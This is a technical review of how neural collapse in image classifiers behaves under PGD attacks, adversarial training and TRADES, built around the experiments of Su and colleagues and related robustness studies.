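According to the margin formula, a network can place its training images on a perfect simplex and still fail under a small attack. Su and colleagues (posted November 2023, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024) examined whether real networks do this by tracking the features of networks with standard training while attacking the training images with PGD.

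### The design of the experiments

Su and colleagues trained a VGG11 and a pre-activation ResNet18 on each of three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in a hundred classes) and ImageNette. VGG11 is a plain stack of convolutional layers, and the pre-activation ResNet18 is a variant that normalises the signal before each convolution instead of after it. They trained each network three times from different random starting weights, for 400 epochs with batches of 128 images. The learning rate began at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, which left 250 epochs at the lowest rate for collapse to develop.

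| Attack | Radius | Step size | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, CIFAR | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 |
| $\ell_2$, CIFAR | 128/255 | 15/255 | 10 |
| $\ell_2$, ImageNette | 1536/255 | 360/255 | 5 |

In every row, the steps add up to more than the radius, so the attack can reach the edge of the allowed region. Su and colleagues used the same radii for their adversarially trained networks.

The main measurements use training images, where the simplex is most likely to survive an attack. The networks did not collapse on clean test images, as Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran had found before, so there was no intact simplex for an attack to destroy.

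### Random noise of the same size

Any change to an image moves its features somewhat, so an attack might disturb the simplex merely because its perturbations are large. To check this, Su and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to every colour value. This noise is at least as large as the attack. Its typical Euclidean length is about 443/255, the same as the longest perturbation the $\ell_\infty$ attack can make, and it moves about a third of the colour values by more than 8/255, the attack's limit for each value.

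Adding noise to the images barely affected collapse. The curves for noisy and clean images were so close that Su and colleagues left the noisy ones out of their plots for standard training.

A linear approximation explains most of the difference between the effects of the attack and of random noise. Let a wrong class's lead be its score minus the right class's score, and let $g$ be the gradient of that lead with respect to the image. Moving every colour value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the lead raises it by $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. Noise of standard deviation $\epsilon$ moves some values in the direction that raises the lead and others in the direction that lowers it, so it typically changes the lead by only $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. If all 3,072 entries of $g$ have the same magnitude, the attack's effect is about 55 times larger.

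Earlier measurements agree with this. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) compared PGD at 8/255 with random noise of about the same length, using a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. PGD moved the features much further, and much more of the movement was in the direction from the true class towards the wrong one.

### Attacked images grouped by true label

PGD at the same radius reduces a standard network's accuracy to almost zero. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by true label, they found neither tight clusters nor a simplex. They conclude that the class means of the attacked images have no meaningful geometric structure. The damage grows with the evaluation radius.

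Misclassification alone would not have produced this result. Suppose the attack spread each class's images evenly over the nine wrong class means of a ten-class simplex. Because the ten class means sum to zero, the average of all but $m_c$ is $-m_c/9$. The attacked means would therefore form a perfect simplex, inverted and a ninth of the original size. Both NC2 measures, divided by the average length where necessary, would be zero. Only the scatter would show the attack, with the trace that Su and colleagues use for NC1 at 720.

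The loss of equal angles therefore suggests that the wrong labels are unevenly distributed, and direct evidence supports this. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) reports that untargeted attacks on pictures of cats tend to produce the label "dog", although such attacks could in principle push them towards any class. Su and colleagues also found that attacked images were spread unequally across the predicted classes.

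### Attacked images grouped by predicted label

Su and colleagues then grouped the attacked images by the label the network gave them. They compared each predicted class's mean with the clean mean of the same class, after subtracting the clean global mean from both, because the usual collapse measures assume balanced classes. They did this for one fully trained run of each network.

The angles between corresponding means were generally small. Su and colleagues give 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) as a reference point, compared with the 1.68 radians between two class means in a ten-class simplex. The lengths of the predicted-class means varied from class to class. The attack moves features from the neighbourhood of the right class mean to that of a wrong one, which Su and colleagues call "cluster leaping". They found the same on CIFAR-100, where two class means are 1.58 radians apart.

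Small angles are weaker evidence than they appear that attacked images move all the way to the wrong class mean, because grouping images by predicted label produces some of the agreement. Suppose every attacked image stops just past the boundary, about halfway between its own class mean and the wrong one, and each predicted class receives equal numbers of images from the other nine. The contributions from the original class means nearly cancel in the average. The mean for predicted class $c$ is then $0.44\,m_c$, which has exactly the same direction as the class mean $m_c$ but less than half its length. The angle would be zero even though each image had moved only about halfway to the wrong class mean.

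The angle is more informative when most images in a predicted class come from one original class. If every image the network classified as a dog was originally a cat, and the attack moved each one only halfway to the dog mean, the predicted-class mean would be 48 degrees from the clean dog mean. The observed angles are much smaller, but the strength of this evidence depends on how mixed the original classes were within each predicted class.

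### Sending every class to the next

A targeted attack removes this ambiguity. Su and colleagues attacked the images of class $i$ so that the network would assign them to class $i+1$, with the last class assigned to the first. In CIFAR-10's usual order, the network labels aeroplanes as cars, cars as birds, and so on, with trucks labelled as aeroplanes. The attack succeeded on every image, so each predicted class received exactly as many images as before, 5,000 on CIFAR-10, and the standard measures applied again.

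Every predicted class now also had a single source class, so an attack that stopped halfway could now be distinguished from a complete one. After a halfway attack, each predicted-class mean would be 48 degrees from its clean counterpart. The means of neighbouring classes in the cycle would also be too close together, because both would contain half of the same clean mean. The measure of unequal angles would be about 0.22 instead of zero.

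Su and colleagues found that this measure approached zero. So did the distance between the attacked means and the final-layer weights of the target classes, which means the two pointed in almost the same directions. Because the weights also align with the clean means, the attacked and clean simplices must have nearly the same directions, and a direct comparison of their angles confirmed this. The typical image had therefore moved most of the way to its target.

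The other two measures did not recover. The class means stayed unequal in length, and the scatter within classes did not converge. Su and colleagues describe the result as a looser structure around the original simplex, with vertices at unequal distances from the centre.

Angles can recover without lengths if the features overshoot the target class mean. Features that start at one class mean and move in a straight line through another, overshooting it by 20% of the distance between them, end up 24% longer than the target mean but only 9 degrees away from it in direction. PGD has no mechanism for stopping the features at the target mean. The projection limits the change in pixels, and the sign step stays the same size however small the gradient becomes, so the attack continues after the network predicts the target label. Images of one class can also stop at different points. If half of them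 cover 80% of the distance and half cover 120%, their average lies exactly on the target mean, but the individual features remain scattered around it.

Su and colleagues repeated the experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette and reached the same conclusions. On ImageNette they also attacked the standard networks under the $\ell_2$ norm.

### Why the features could have gone elsewhere

Su and colleagues point out that the untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label, which requires the features to leave the right class but not to approach any other class.

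The gradient of the loss makes the point precisely. If $y$ is the true class and $p_k$ the probability that the network gives to class $k$, the gradient with respect to the features is

$$\nabla_h L = \sum_{k\ne y} p_k\,(w_k - w_y).$$

At the mean of a perfectly collapsed class, all wrong classes have the same probability. The weight vectors sum to zero, so the gradient points along $-w_y$, directly away from the right class and not towards any particular wrong one. If features kept moving in this direction on CIFAR-10, the network would misclassify the images, but the features would end up 84 degrees from each of the nine wrong class means, far from every vertex of the simplex.

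This direction is unstable, however. If one wrong class $k$ gets slightly ahead of the others, its probability grows, its term dominates the sum, and the gradient turns towards $w_k - w_y$. Moving a feature a given distance towards a single wrong class also raises that class's lead over the true class by a third more than moving it the same distance directly away from the true class. If the movement is long enough, aiming at one class gives the higher loss.

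In a collapsed network, $w_k - w_y$ is parallel to $m_k - m_y$, the direction from the mean of class $y$ to the mean of class $k$. Roth and colleagues proved that an attacker who could move features directly and was aiming for class $k$ should move them along $w_k - w_y$. A real attacker can only change pixels, and the proof does not guarantee that changing pixels can produce this movement. In their experiments, though, features moved along this direction at a nearly constant rate as the perturbation grew. It remained an open question which property of the networks makes this possible.

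They also found that attacked images go past the boundary. On the straight path from the clean to the attacked image, the wrong class overtook the right one after 43% of the distance on average. DeepFool estimated that the nearest boundary was 0.37 from the attacked images and 0.27 from the clean ones. DeepFool tends to overestimate such distances, so the difference is uncertain, but both results are consistent with features moving well into the wrong class's region.

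The tendency of attacked points to move to particular wrong classes must originate before the final layer. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* attributes the confusion of cats with dogs to the closeness of their features in a standard network. Closeness cannot fully explain the confusion in a fully collapsed network, because the cat mean is as far from the dog mean as from the ship mean. However, a small change in pixels can still move the features more easily in some directions than in others, since neural collapse does not constrain this.

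### Collapse on clean images and accuracy under attack

Collapse on clean training images is therefore not evidence that a network is robust. The networks of Su and colleagues came close to the ideal geometry on the same images that they misclassified under attack. In the margin formula, this means that the Lipschitz constant $L$ is too large. For example, ten class means of length 10 are 14.9 apart. If an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of radius 8/255 moves features from one mean to another, $L$ must be at least 8.6, which is twice the largest value for which the formula guarantees robustness.

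The same movement occurs on images the network was not trained on. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with 20 rounds of AutoPGD at 8/255 and compared each image's features with the class averages after every block of layers. The features of clean images moved steadily closer in direction to their own class average, while those of attacked images turned away from it towards the average of a wrong class in the last layers. Earlier layers kept more of the original information.

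Under attack, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 4.9% in a ResNet20 whose last several layers all showed collapse, and from 92.2% to 4.9% in an ordinary ResNet18 without pronounced clustering. The extra collapse brought no visible benefit, but this is not a controlled comparison because the networks also differ in architecture.

Encouraging tight classes during training does not make networks robust either. *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026) added a penalty on the scatter within classes relative to the separation between them. The resulting classifiers had near-zero accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The paper also gives a counterexample showing that good geometry on clean images cannot by itself guarantee robustness. The penalty covers only part of neural collapse, since it does not require equal angles between class means or classifier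 weights aligned with them.

Collapse may still contribute to the modest gains that Papyan and colleagues measured late in training, because gains that small would not show in these near-zero accuracies at 8/255.

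## Adversarial training at a fixed radius: clean and attacked images share one simplex

Adversarial training keeps the features of attacked images near the right class means, at least on the training set. Su and colleagues reused the architectures and 400-epoch schedule from their standard-training experiments, but updated the weights only on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. By the end of training, the networks classified every training image correctly, with and without an attack.

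### Two sets of features, one set of directions

As the loss on attacked training images approached zero, the measures of collapse fell for both clean and attacked images. The average angle between corresponding clean and attacked class means approached zero too, and Su and colleagues conclude that the clean and attacked simplices are exactly the same. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, and with $\ell_2$ attacks.

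"Exactly the same" is a little too strong, because the angle doesn't depend on length. If the attack moved every image 20% of the way towards other class means, spread evenly over the nine alternatives, the attacked class means would keep their directions but be 22% shorter. Comparing lengths would show whether the simplices are also the same size.

The attacked images stayed more widely scattered around their class means than the clean ones. Gaussian noise did not increase the scatter, and the curves for noisy and clean images coincided. This difference is expected, because an attack pushes an image's features towards a boundary, and that boundary can differ between images of the same class.

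Adversarial training limits how strongly the network can amplify a perturbation, a factor in the margin formula that neural collapse leaves unconstrained. With ten class means of length 10, the decision boundary lies 7.45 from each mean, and a network that withstands the attack must keep the features of attacked images from crossing it. This limit applies only near the training images and only to the perturbations that PGD finds.

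### Why the clean images collapse as well

Existing theory partly explains why the attacked images collapse. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) treat the features as variables that training can set freely. They prove that, under this assumption, the global minima of cross-entropy with weight decay are all simplices and there are no other local minima. Adversarial training fits the network to attacked images with their true labels, so a similar result is plausible there.

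The theory does not strictly cover this case, though. The attacked images change whenever the network changes, and a model with free features has no input images to perturb. Zhu and colleagues named adversarial training as future work, and Su and colleagues suggest that a theory of collapse in robust networks may need a different model.

The clustering of clean images is harder to explain, because the training loss doesn't include them. Each clean image is one of the points within its own attack radius, so if the worst loss within that radius is close to zero, the clean loss must be too. This is only part of the explanation, because a low loss only requires the right class to lead by a wide margin, and features can achieve that at many different distances from their class mean. Experiments show that clean images form tighter clusters than attacked ones, but the training objective doesn't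 guarantee this.

### The angle grows before it shrinks

The two simplices did not share their directions throughout training. The angle between clean and attacked class means first grew and then gradually fell.

Su and colleagues attribute the growth in the angle to the rising success of the attacks. Early in training, the network misclassifies many images even without an attack, and its accuracy under attack is only slightly lower. The attack cannot yet move features far from the clean class means. As clean accuracy rises and clusters form, more attacks succeed and the angle grows. Their explanation deals mainly with this rise, but the later fall presumably begins when the network also learns to classify the attacked training images correctly.

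However, successful attacks rotate a class mean only if the errors are spread unevenly over the other classes. Evenly spread errors only shorten the mean. For example, if 10% of each class moves to the mean of the next class in the list, each class mean rotates by about 6 degrees, and if 30% moves, it rotates by about 24 degrees.

One could test this explanation by recording, at each epoch, which label the network gives to every attacked training image and averaging the clean class means in those proportions. If the explanation is right, the angles calculated from these averages should rise and then fall with the measured ones. A measured angle well above the calculated one would mean that attacks also shift the features of images that keep their label. A separate check would be to compute the angle from only the images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. If changed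 labels account for the growth, this angle should stay small throughout training.

### A nearest-mean rule that resists the attack

Su and colleagues point out that the shared simplex yields a simple robust classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean. On the attacked training images, this rule almost always predicts the same class as the network.

The nearest-mean rule is robust on the training images because the network classifies all the attacked versions correctly and, by NC4, the rule gives nearly the same answers as the network. If the two disagreed on 1% of the attacked images, the rule would still be right on 99%. Adversarial training fitted the network to these images with their true labels, which partly explains the rule's accuracy. That accuracy confirms that collapse extends to the attacked images, but it is not independent evidence that class means protect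 a network.

The attack also targeted the network, whereas an attacker facing the nearest-mean rule could compute gradients from the distances to the class means. Under NC4, the two classifiers agree on the measured images, but they may still disagree elsewhere within the radius. Attacking the rule directly would be a fairer test, preferably on images not used in training.

### Test images

On test images, the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained networks was below 40%, and the features of attacked images did not form a simplex. Su and colleagues also found that features of test data were further from collapse after robust training than after standard training.

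They attribute the missing simplex to the low accuracy. Low accuracy rules out tight clusters when images are grouped by true label, but the class means lose their equal lengths and angles only if the errors are also uneven, as they were in the attacks on standard networks.

Hui and colleagues distinguish between strong and weak test collapse. In strong test collapse, the features of every new image converge to the point for its most probable class. In weak test collapse, they converge to one of $C$ points, which may be the wrong one. Strong collapse is unrealistic as a general property of training because it would have to hold for training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten images would have features good enough for the best possible classifier. Weak collapse is possible in principle, and Hui and colleagues looked for it by running k-means, a standard clustering algorithm,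 on the features of clean test images. A ResNet18 with standard training on CIFAR-10 showed neither kind. The same procedure on attacked test images would show whether their features gather at wrong class means or lie scattered between the clusters.

Collapse on training images can weaken while performance on new images improves. When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the scatter of test features fell but the scatter of training features rose. They stopped each run at the same very low training loss, so features from the larger training sets might have collapsed further with longer training. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the lower test scatter, since a network that makes fewer errors will nearly always have less of it.

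Theory gives little reason to expect collapse on training images to carry over to new ones. Zhu and colleagues note that infinitely many networks can collapse on the same training set and still differ greatly on new data. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (NeurIPS 2025) separates collapse from performance on new data by using grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it performs well on new data. The paper concludes that good performance on new data does not require neural collapse. This result concerns clean accuracy, so it bears only indirectly on robust accuracy.

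### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, while the loss on attacked training images continues to fall. They call this robust overfitting. Standard training usually has no comparable decline, which is why people commonly train ordinary networks for as long as they can.

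| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

In the first of these runs, clean test accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% while robust accuracy fell by eight points. The decline didn't show up on the training images either. Rice and colleagues tried smoother learning-rate schedules, larger networks, penalties on the weights and several kinds of data augmentation, but none of them removed the problem without other drawbacks. The simplest remedy, which worked about as well as any other, was to hold out 1,000 training images, attack them after each epoch, and keep the network that did best on them.

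The decline in robust accuracy overlaps with the phase in which collapse sets in. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. Su and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule, batch size and attack settings, but trained to epoch 400 so that the networks could reach the terminal phase. They therefore measured the shared simplex in networks long past the usual peak. They report a robust accuracy of less than 40%, whereas a pre-activation ResNet18 in the experiments of Rice and colleagues reached 53.3% at its best epoch.

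This is almost the reverse of what Papyan and colleagues saw in standard training, where robustness increased during the terminal phase. The drop in the learning rate lets the network fit its attacked training images more closely, which could produce both the collapse on those images and the decline on new ones, so collapse doesn't necessarily cause robust overfitting.

Su and colleagues also saw robust overfitting, but in the final stage of adversarial training the robust test accuracy rose again, and so did the NC2 deviation on test images. Taken at face value, the networks became more robust as their class means became less regular. This evidence is weak, however, because the formula they print, the raw standard deviation of lengths, also rises when all features grow. Reporting the relative spread of lengths separately from the angles would show whether the simplex became less regular.

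### What changes after the peak

Two recent studies examine what networks learn during robust overfitting, though neither is about neural collapse. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, argue that networks stop using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help distinguish cars and trucks from animals. But a car's wheels also raise the score for "truck", which increases the loss when the label allows only one right answer. Late in training, the network can lower its loss by relying on features that only cars have.

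To measure this, they multiplied each feature of an attacked test image by its weight in the true class's score. They averaged the resulting vectors within each class, took the cosine between every two classes, and added up the positive values. The sum counts each pair twice, so ten classes give 90 terms. For a ResNet18 trained at 8/255, the sum was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at the most robust epoch and 9.0 at the end. Robust accuracy at the same points was 36.9%, 47.8% and 42.5%. Training on softened labels from another network largely prevented the late drop in both the sum and robust accuracy, which fits the explanation but does not isolate the cause.

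A perfectly collapsed network can have a high or a low sum, so a lower sum is not by itself a sign of collapse. Suppose each class has one feature that is 1 for that class and 0 for the others. The class means form a simplex and the sum is zero. Now suppose there are 252 features, one for every set of five classes out of ten, and each is 1 for the classes in its set and 0 for the rest. The centered class means again form a simplex, with all cosines equal to −1/9. But any two classes share 56 of the 126 features active for each, so with weights aligned to the class means every cosine in the sum is 0.44 and the total is 40. The decline from 25.6 to 9.0 could therefore happen without any change in NC1 to NC4. If Wei and colleagues are right about the cause of robust overfitting, the usual collapse measures may not detect it at all.

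Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to particular training images. They trained 60 ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each, and examined each network at its most robust epoch. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. For a much larger network, the number was 1,559, so the images are not simply mislabelled or damaged. Smaller networks seem unable to represent the features that would identify these images reliably under attack.

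Lee and Chung argue that further training makes the network memorise accidental details of these images instead. They prove this for a simplified two-layer network that cannot represent the useful feature of the difficult images. The memorised noise eventually overwhelms the useful signal the network learned from the other images.

A network cannot collapse fully on its attacked training images while it still misclassifies a tenth of them. If those 5,217 images were spread evenly over the wrong class means and all the others sat exactly on the right ones, the NC1 trace would be about 2.5. To bring it near zero, the network has to fit the images whose memorisation Lee and Chung blame for robust overfitting. Training without these images and measuring collapse at the end would help to separate the effect of memorisation from that of the geometry. If the simplex still formed but robust test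 accuracy no longer declined, the decline would be due to memorisation, not the geometry.

### The optimiser also matters

The amount of collapse depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that uses gradients to update the weights. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) carried out about 3,900 standard training runs with small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Networks collapsed with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Adam, which rescales each gradient entry by its recent size. They did not collapse with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights instead of adding it to the gradient. A ResNet9 fitted the FashionMNIST training data almost perfectly with either Adam or AdamW, but its NC1 measure ended at 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW. The mismatch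 between weights and class means ended at 0.29 with Adam and 0.78 with AdamW.

Weight decay was necessary for clear collapse within a normal training run. Part of the reason is simple. Under NC2 and NC3, the weight vectors of all classes must sum to zero. For an image with label $y$, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to $w_c$ is

$$\left(p_c - \mathbf{1}[c=y]\right)h ,$$

where the bracket is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. The probabilities sum to one, and so do the brackets, so the gradients for all classes add up to zero. SGD on the loss alone can never change the sum of the weight vectors, and only weight decay shrinks it. The calculation is equally valid when $h$ comes from an attacked image.

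The shrinkage can be slow. Rice and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005. Without momentum, which speeds up the process, these settings would reduce the sum to about 14% of its starting value over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10. After two tenfold drops in the learning rate, the same reduction would take 10,000 epochs.

A comparison between robust and ordinary networks must therefore use the same optimiser, learning rate, momentum and weight decay for both. Otherwise a robust network trained with AdamW could appear less collapsed than an ordinary one trained with SGD for reasons unrelated to attacks. Su and colleagues used SGD and the same schedule for both kinds of training, which removes the most obvious problem. Matching the final training loss would not be enough, because Zhao and colleagues found two runs with different momentum that reached almost the same loss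 but clearly different amounts of collapse.

Weight decay is especially awkward to vary because it also affects robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced this overfitting somewhat, but eliminated it only when the decay was so strong that the network fitted poorly. If a change in weight decay altered both the simplex and the robust test accuracy, the experiment alone could not show that one had caused the other.

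## TRADES training: robustness without neural collapse

Su and colleagues found that networks trained with TRADES, a second robust training method, fit their training data as well as adversarially trained networks do, but without forming a simplex. This suggests that a robust network does not need the structure seen under adversarial training, where clean and attacked training images end up sharing one simplex.

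### The two terms of the loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived TRADES by splitting the errors under attack into two kinds. Either the network already misclassifies the clean image, or it classifies the clean image correctly but a decision boundary lies within the attack radius. The error rate under attack is the sum of the clean error and this "boundary error". Gradient descent can't minimise counts of errors directly, because counts change in jumps, so Zhang and colleagues replaced both parts with smooth upper bounds. In the form that Su and colleagues use, the loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

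$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\, f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Keeping it small keeps the network's prediction steady within the radius, which pushes decision boundaries away from the image.

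The constant $\beta$ controls how much weight TRADES gives to stable predictions under attack relative to clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7% and robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. Su and colleagues set $\beta$ to 6, following the original TRADES paper.

The second term of the TRADES loss doesn't contain the label, so a network could bring it to zero by giving every image the same probabilities, with no class structure. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the tension between accuracy and robustness with a line divided into segments as wide as the attack radius, with labels that alternate from one segment to the next. A classifier that labels every point correctly fails on all of them under attack, because a neighbouring segment is always within reach. A classifier that always gives the same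 answer is wrong about half the points, with or without an attack.

### An attack without a label

In adversarial training, PGD perturbs training images to increase the cross-entropy for the true label, whereas in TRADES it increases the divergence between the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed images.

The two attacks are almost the same when the network classifies an image correctly and with near certainty. If the probability of "cat" is 1 on the clean image, the divergence reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability of "cat" on the attacked image, which is the cross-entropy. The attacks differ when the network is unsure or wrong. If it mistakes a cat for a dog, the attack in adversarial training pushes the image further from "cat", while the TRADES attack pushes it away from "dog" and may well lead the network to predict "cat".

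The TRADES attack also needs a different starting point. The divergence is zero at the clean image, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero and PGD would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore first add Gaussian noise to the image, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of one brightness level.

### High collapse measures at low loss

Su and colleagues trained both their architectures with TRADES, and both terms of the loss fell towards zero. But on CIFAR-10, the measures of collapse stayed roughly ten times as high as under adversarial training, for clean and attacked images alike. The class means did not approach a simplex, even long after the networks had fitted the training images. The result was the same on CIFAR-100 with both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, and on ImageNette with $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

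The NC1 trace is a ratio of variances, so a value ten times as high means the features scatter about 3.2 times as widely relative to the distances between class means. Different feature magnitudes cannot explain the gap in this trace or in the angles, but they could explain part of the gap in class-mean lengths if the curves show the raw standard deviation.

A difference in training settings is harder to exclude. Su and colleagues ran adversarial training with the code of Rice and colleagues and TRADES with its original code. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two codebases. Weight decay is 0.0005 in the Rice code and 0.0002 in the TRADES code, and the attacks start from different random noise. During the attack, batch normalisation, which rescales features by their average and spread, uses statistics of the current batch in the Rice code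 and stored statistics in the TRADES code. If Su and colleagues kept these defaults, their TRADES networks had less than half the weight decay of the others. Zhao and colleagues found weight decay necessary for clear collapse within a normal run of standard training, so the weaker setting could account for some of the tenfold difference. Repeating the comparison with identical settings would take little compute.

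### Why the simplex may fail to form

A plausible explanation is that the second term only compares two predictions, without using the correct label. Suppose the network makes the same prediction, with a 90% probability of "cat", for both the clean and the attacked version of a cat image. The second term is then zero, so it does not pull the attacked features towards the cat mean. Adversarial training would keep pushing those features until the network was more certain.

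The second term can even keep the clean features from moving closer to their class mean. Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and the attacked probability of "cat" is stuck at 90%. If the clean probability is 99%, the clean cross-entropy is 0.01 and six times the divergence is 0.43, for a total of 0.44. If the clean probability drops to 90%, the total falls to 0.11. Moving the clean features much closer to their class mean therefore raises the loss unless the attacked features move with them.

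This explanation is incomplete, though. Once the clean predictions are nearly certain, the divergence becomes the cross-entropy of the attacked image, and TRADES pulls attacked features in much the same way as adversarial training. The loss also allows a simplex. If training could set all features freely, it could make each attacked feature equal to its clean counterpart. That would leave only the ordinary cross-entropy, and Zhu and colleagues proved that its minima under weight decay are simplices. So a collapsed solution exists in theory, but the matching term may delay collapse, or real networks may be unable to reach that solution.

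Varying $\beta$ could test this explanation. At $\beta = 0$ TRADES is standard training, which does collapse, so the simplex must disappear somewhere between 0 and 6. If the matching term is responsible, the collapse measures should rise steadily with $\beta$. Training past epoch 400 would show whether TRADES networks are just slow to collapse, in which case the measures should keep falling.

A fair comparison should also evaluate the two methods at epochs with equal clean cross-entropy. Features can tighten considerably as the loss falls from 0.01 to 0.001, though both values look like zero on most plots.

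It would also help to separate the effects of the attack and the loss. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained networks with all four combinations of the two attacks and the two losses, but they measured accuracy, not collapse. If the TRADES loss prevents the simplex, networks trained with it should lack one under either attack.

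A narrower change would replace the divergence with the cross-entropy between the clean and attacked predictions. The two differ only by the entropy of the clean prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. Since this entropy doesn't depend on the perturbation, the attack would stay the same, but the second term would fall as the network became more certain. If a simplex then appeared, the lack of pressure towards certainty would probably explain why standard TRADES doesn't produce one.

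### Robust accuracy of the two methods

Networks trained with TRADES are about as robust as adversarially trained ones, and usually slightly more so. Without comparable robustness, TRADES would not be a useful counterexample. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 test images at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, for wide ResNets (larger relatives of the ResNet18) at their most robust epoch. All the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack or a comparable mixture of strong attacks.

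| Comparison | Adversarial training, clean / robust | TRADES, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 84.9% / 50.8% | 82.7% / 51.9% |
| Same, with 500,000 extra images | 90.9% / 58.4% | 88.4% / 59.5% |
| Pang and colleagues, weight decay 0.0005 | 86.1% / 52.2% | 84.0% / 53.8% |
| Same, weight decay 0.0002 | 86.1% / 48.7% | 84.5% / 50.9% |

In the first row, TRADES has a 2.1-point higher error rate on clean images but a 3.2-point lower boundary error rate, which is the trade-off its loss was designed to make. Adversarial training at a slightly larger radius closes most of the gap.

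The original TRADES paper reported a much larger advantage, 56.6% against 47.0%. Rice and colleagues showed that early stopping could account for it. The TRADES code stops one epoch after the learning rate drops, before robust overfitting has done much damage, and adversarial training did just as well when they stopped it early too. Gowal and colleagues disagree that the methods are equal, which may be because Rice and colleagues tested with PGD. Both of Gowal and colleagues' networks scored 53.9% against 40 rounds of PGD, and only stronger attacks showed a difference between them.

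Training settings matter as much as the choice of method. In tests by Pang and colleagues, adversarial training reached 52.2% with the settings of Rice and colleagues, while TRADES reached 51.5% with its original settings. Comparing the two released codebases would therefore have reversed the ranking of the two methods.

None of the networks in the table had trained as long as the ones in which Su and colleagues measured collapse. The closest comparison comes from Rice and colleagues, who ran TRADES to the end of its schedule and saw robust accuracy fall from 55.9% to 49.4%. Adversarial training ended at 48.6%, but the two evaluations may have used slightly different versions of PGD, so the 0.8-point gap means little. If these networks resemble those of Su and colleagues, they differ tenfold in collapse but barely in robust accuracy.

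### Necessary, sufficient or merely related

Su and colleagues present TRADES as a counterexample to the claim that robustness requires neural collapse. Lee and Chung's 60 networks are further counterexamples, because at their most robust epoch they still misclassified too many training images to have collapsed fully. These networks support the same conclusion even for readers who doubt the TRADES result because of its training settings.

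The margin formula shows how a network can be robust without collapse. With ten class means of length 10, a feature at its class mean is 7.45 from the decision boundary, while a feature 3 away from its mean may be only 4.45 from it. The guaranteed radius stays the same if the Lipschitz constant is 40% lower, because a given change in pixels then moves the features less. The second term of TRADES acts on this sensitivity fairly directly, since it penalises any change of prediction within the attack radius.

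The exceptions show that robustness doesn't require *complete* collapse. A TRADES network still has to put the features of each class on the right side of every boundary, with or without an attack, and that requires some clustering. How much is an open question, and a measure "ten times as high" as a very small number may still be fairly small.

Collapse is not sufficient for robustness, since standard networks collapse and still fail under PGD. Alqithami cites these results to argue that robustness should be tested separately from the compactness of clean features. That is sound advice for evaluating a classifier, but the two properties could still be related. Among networks trained by one method, those with tighter clusters could consistently have higher robust accuracy, even if a network trained by another method had looser clusters and was more robust than all of them.

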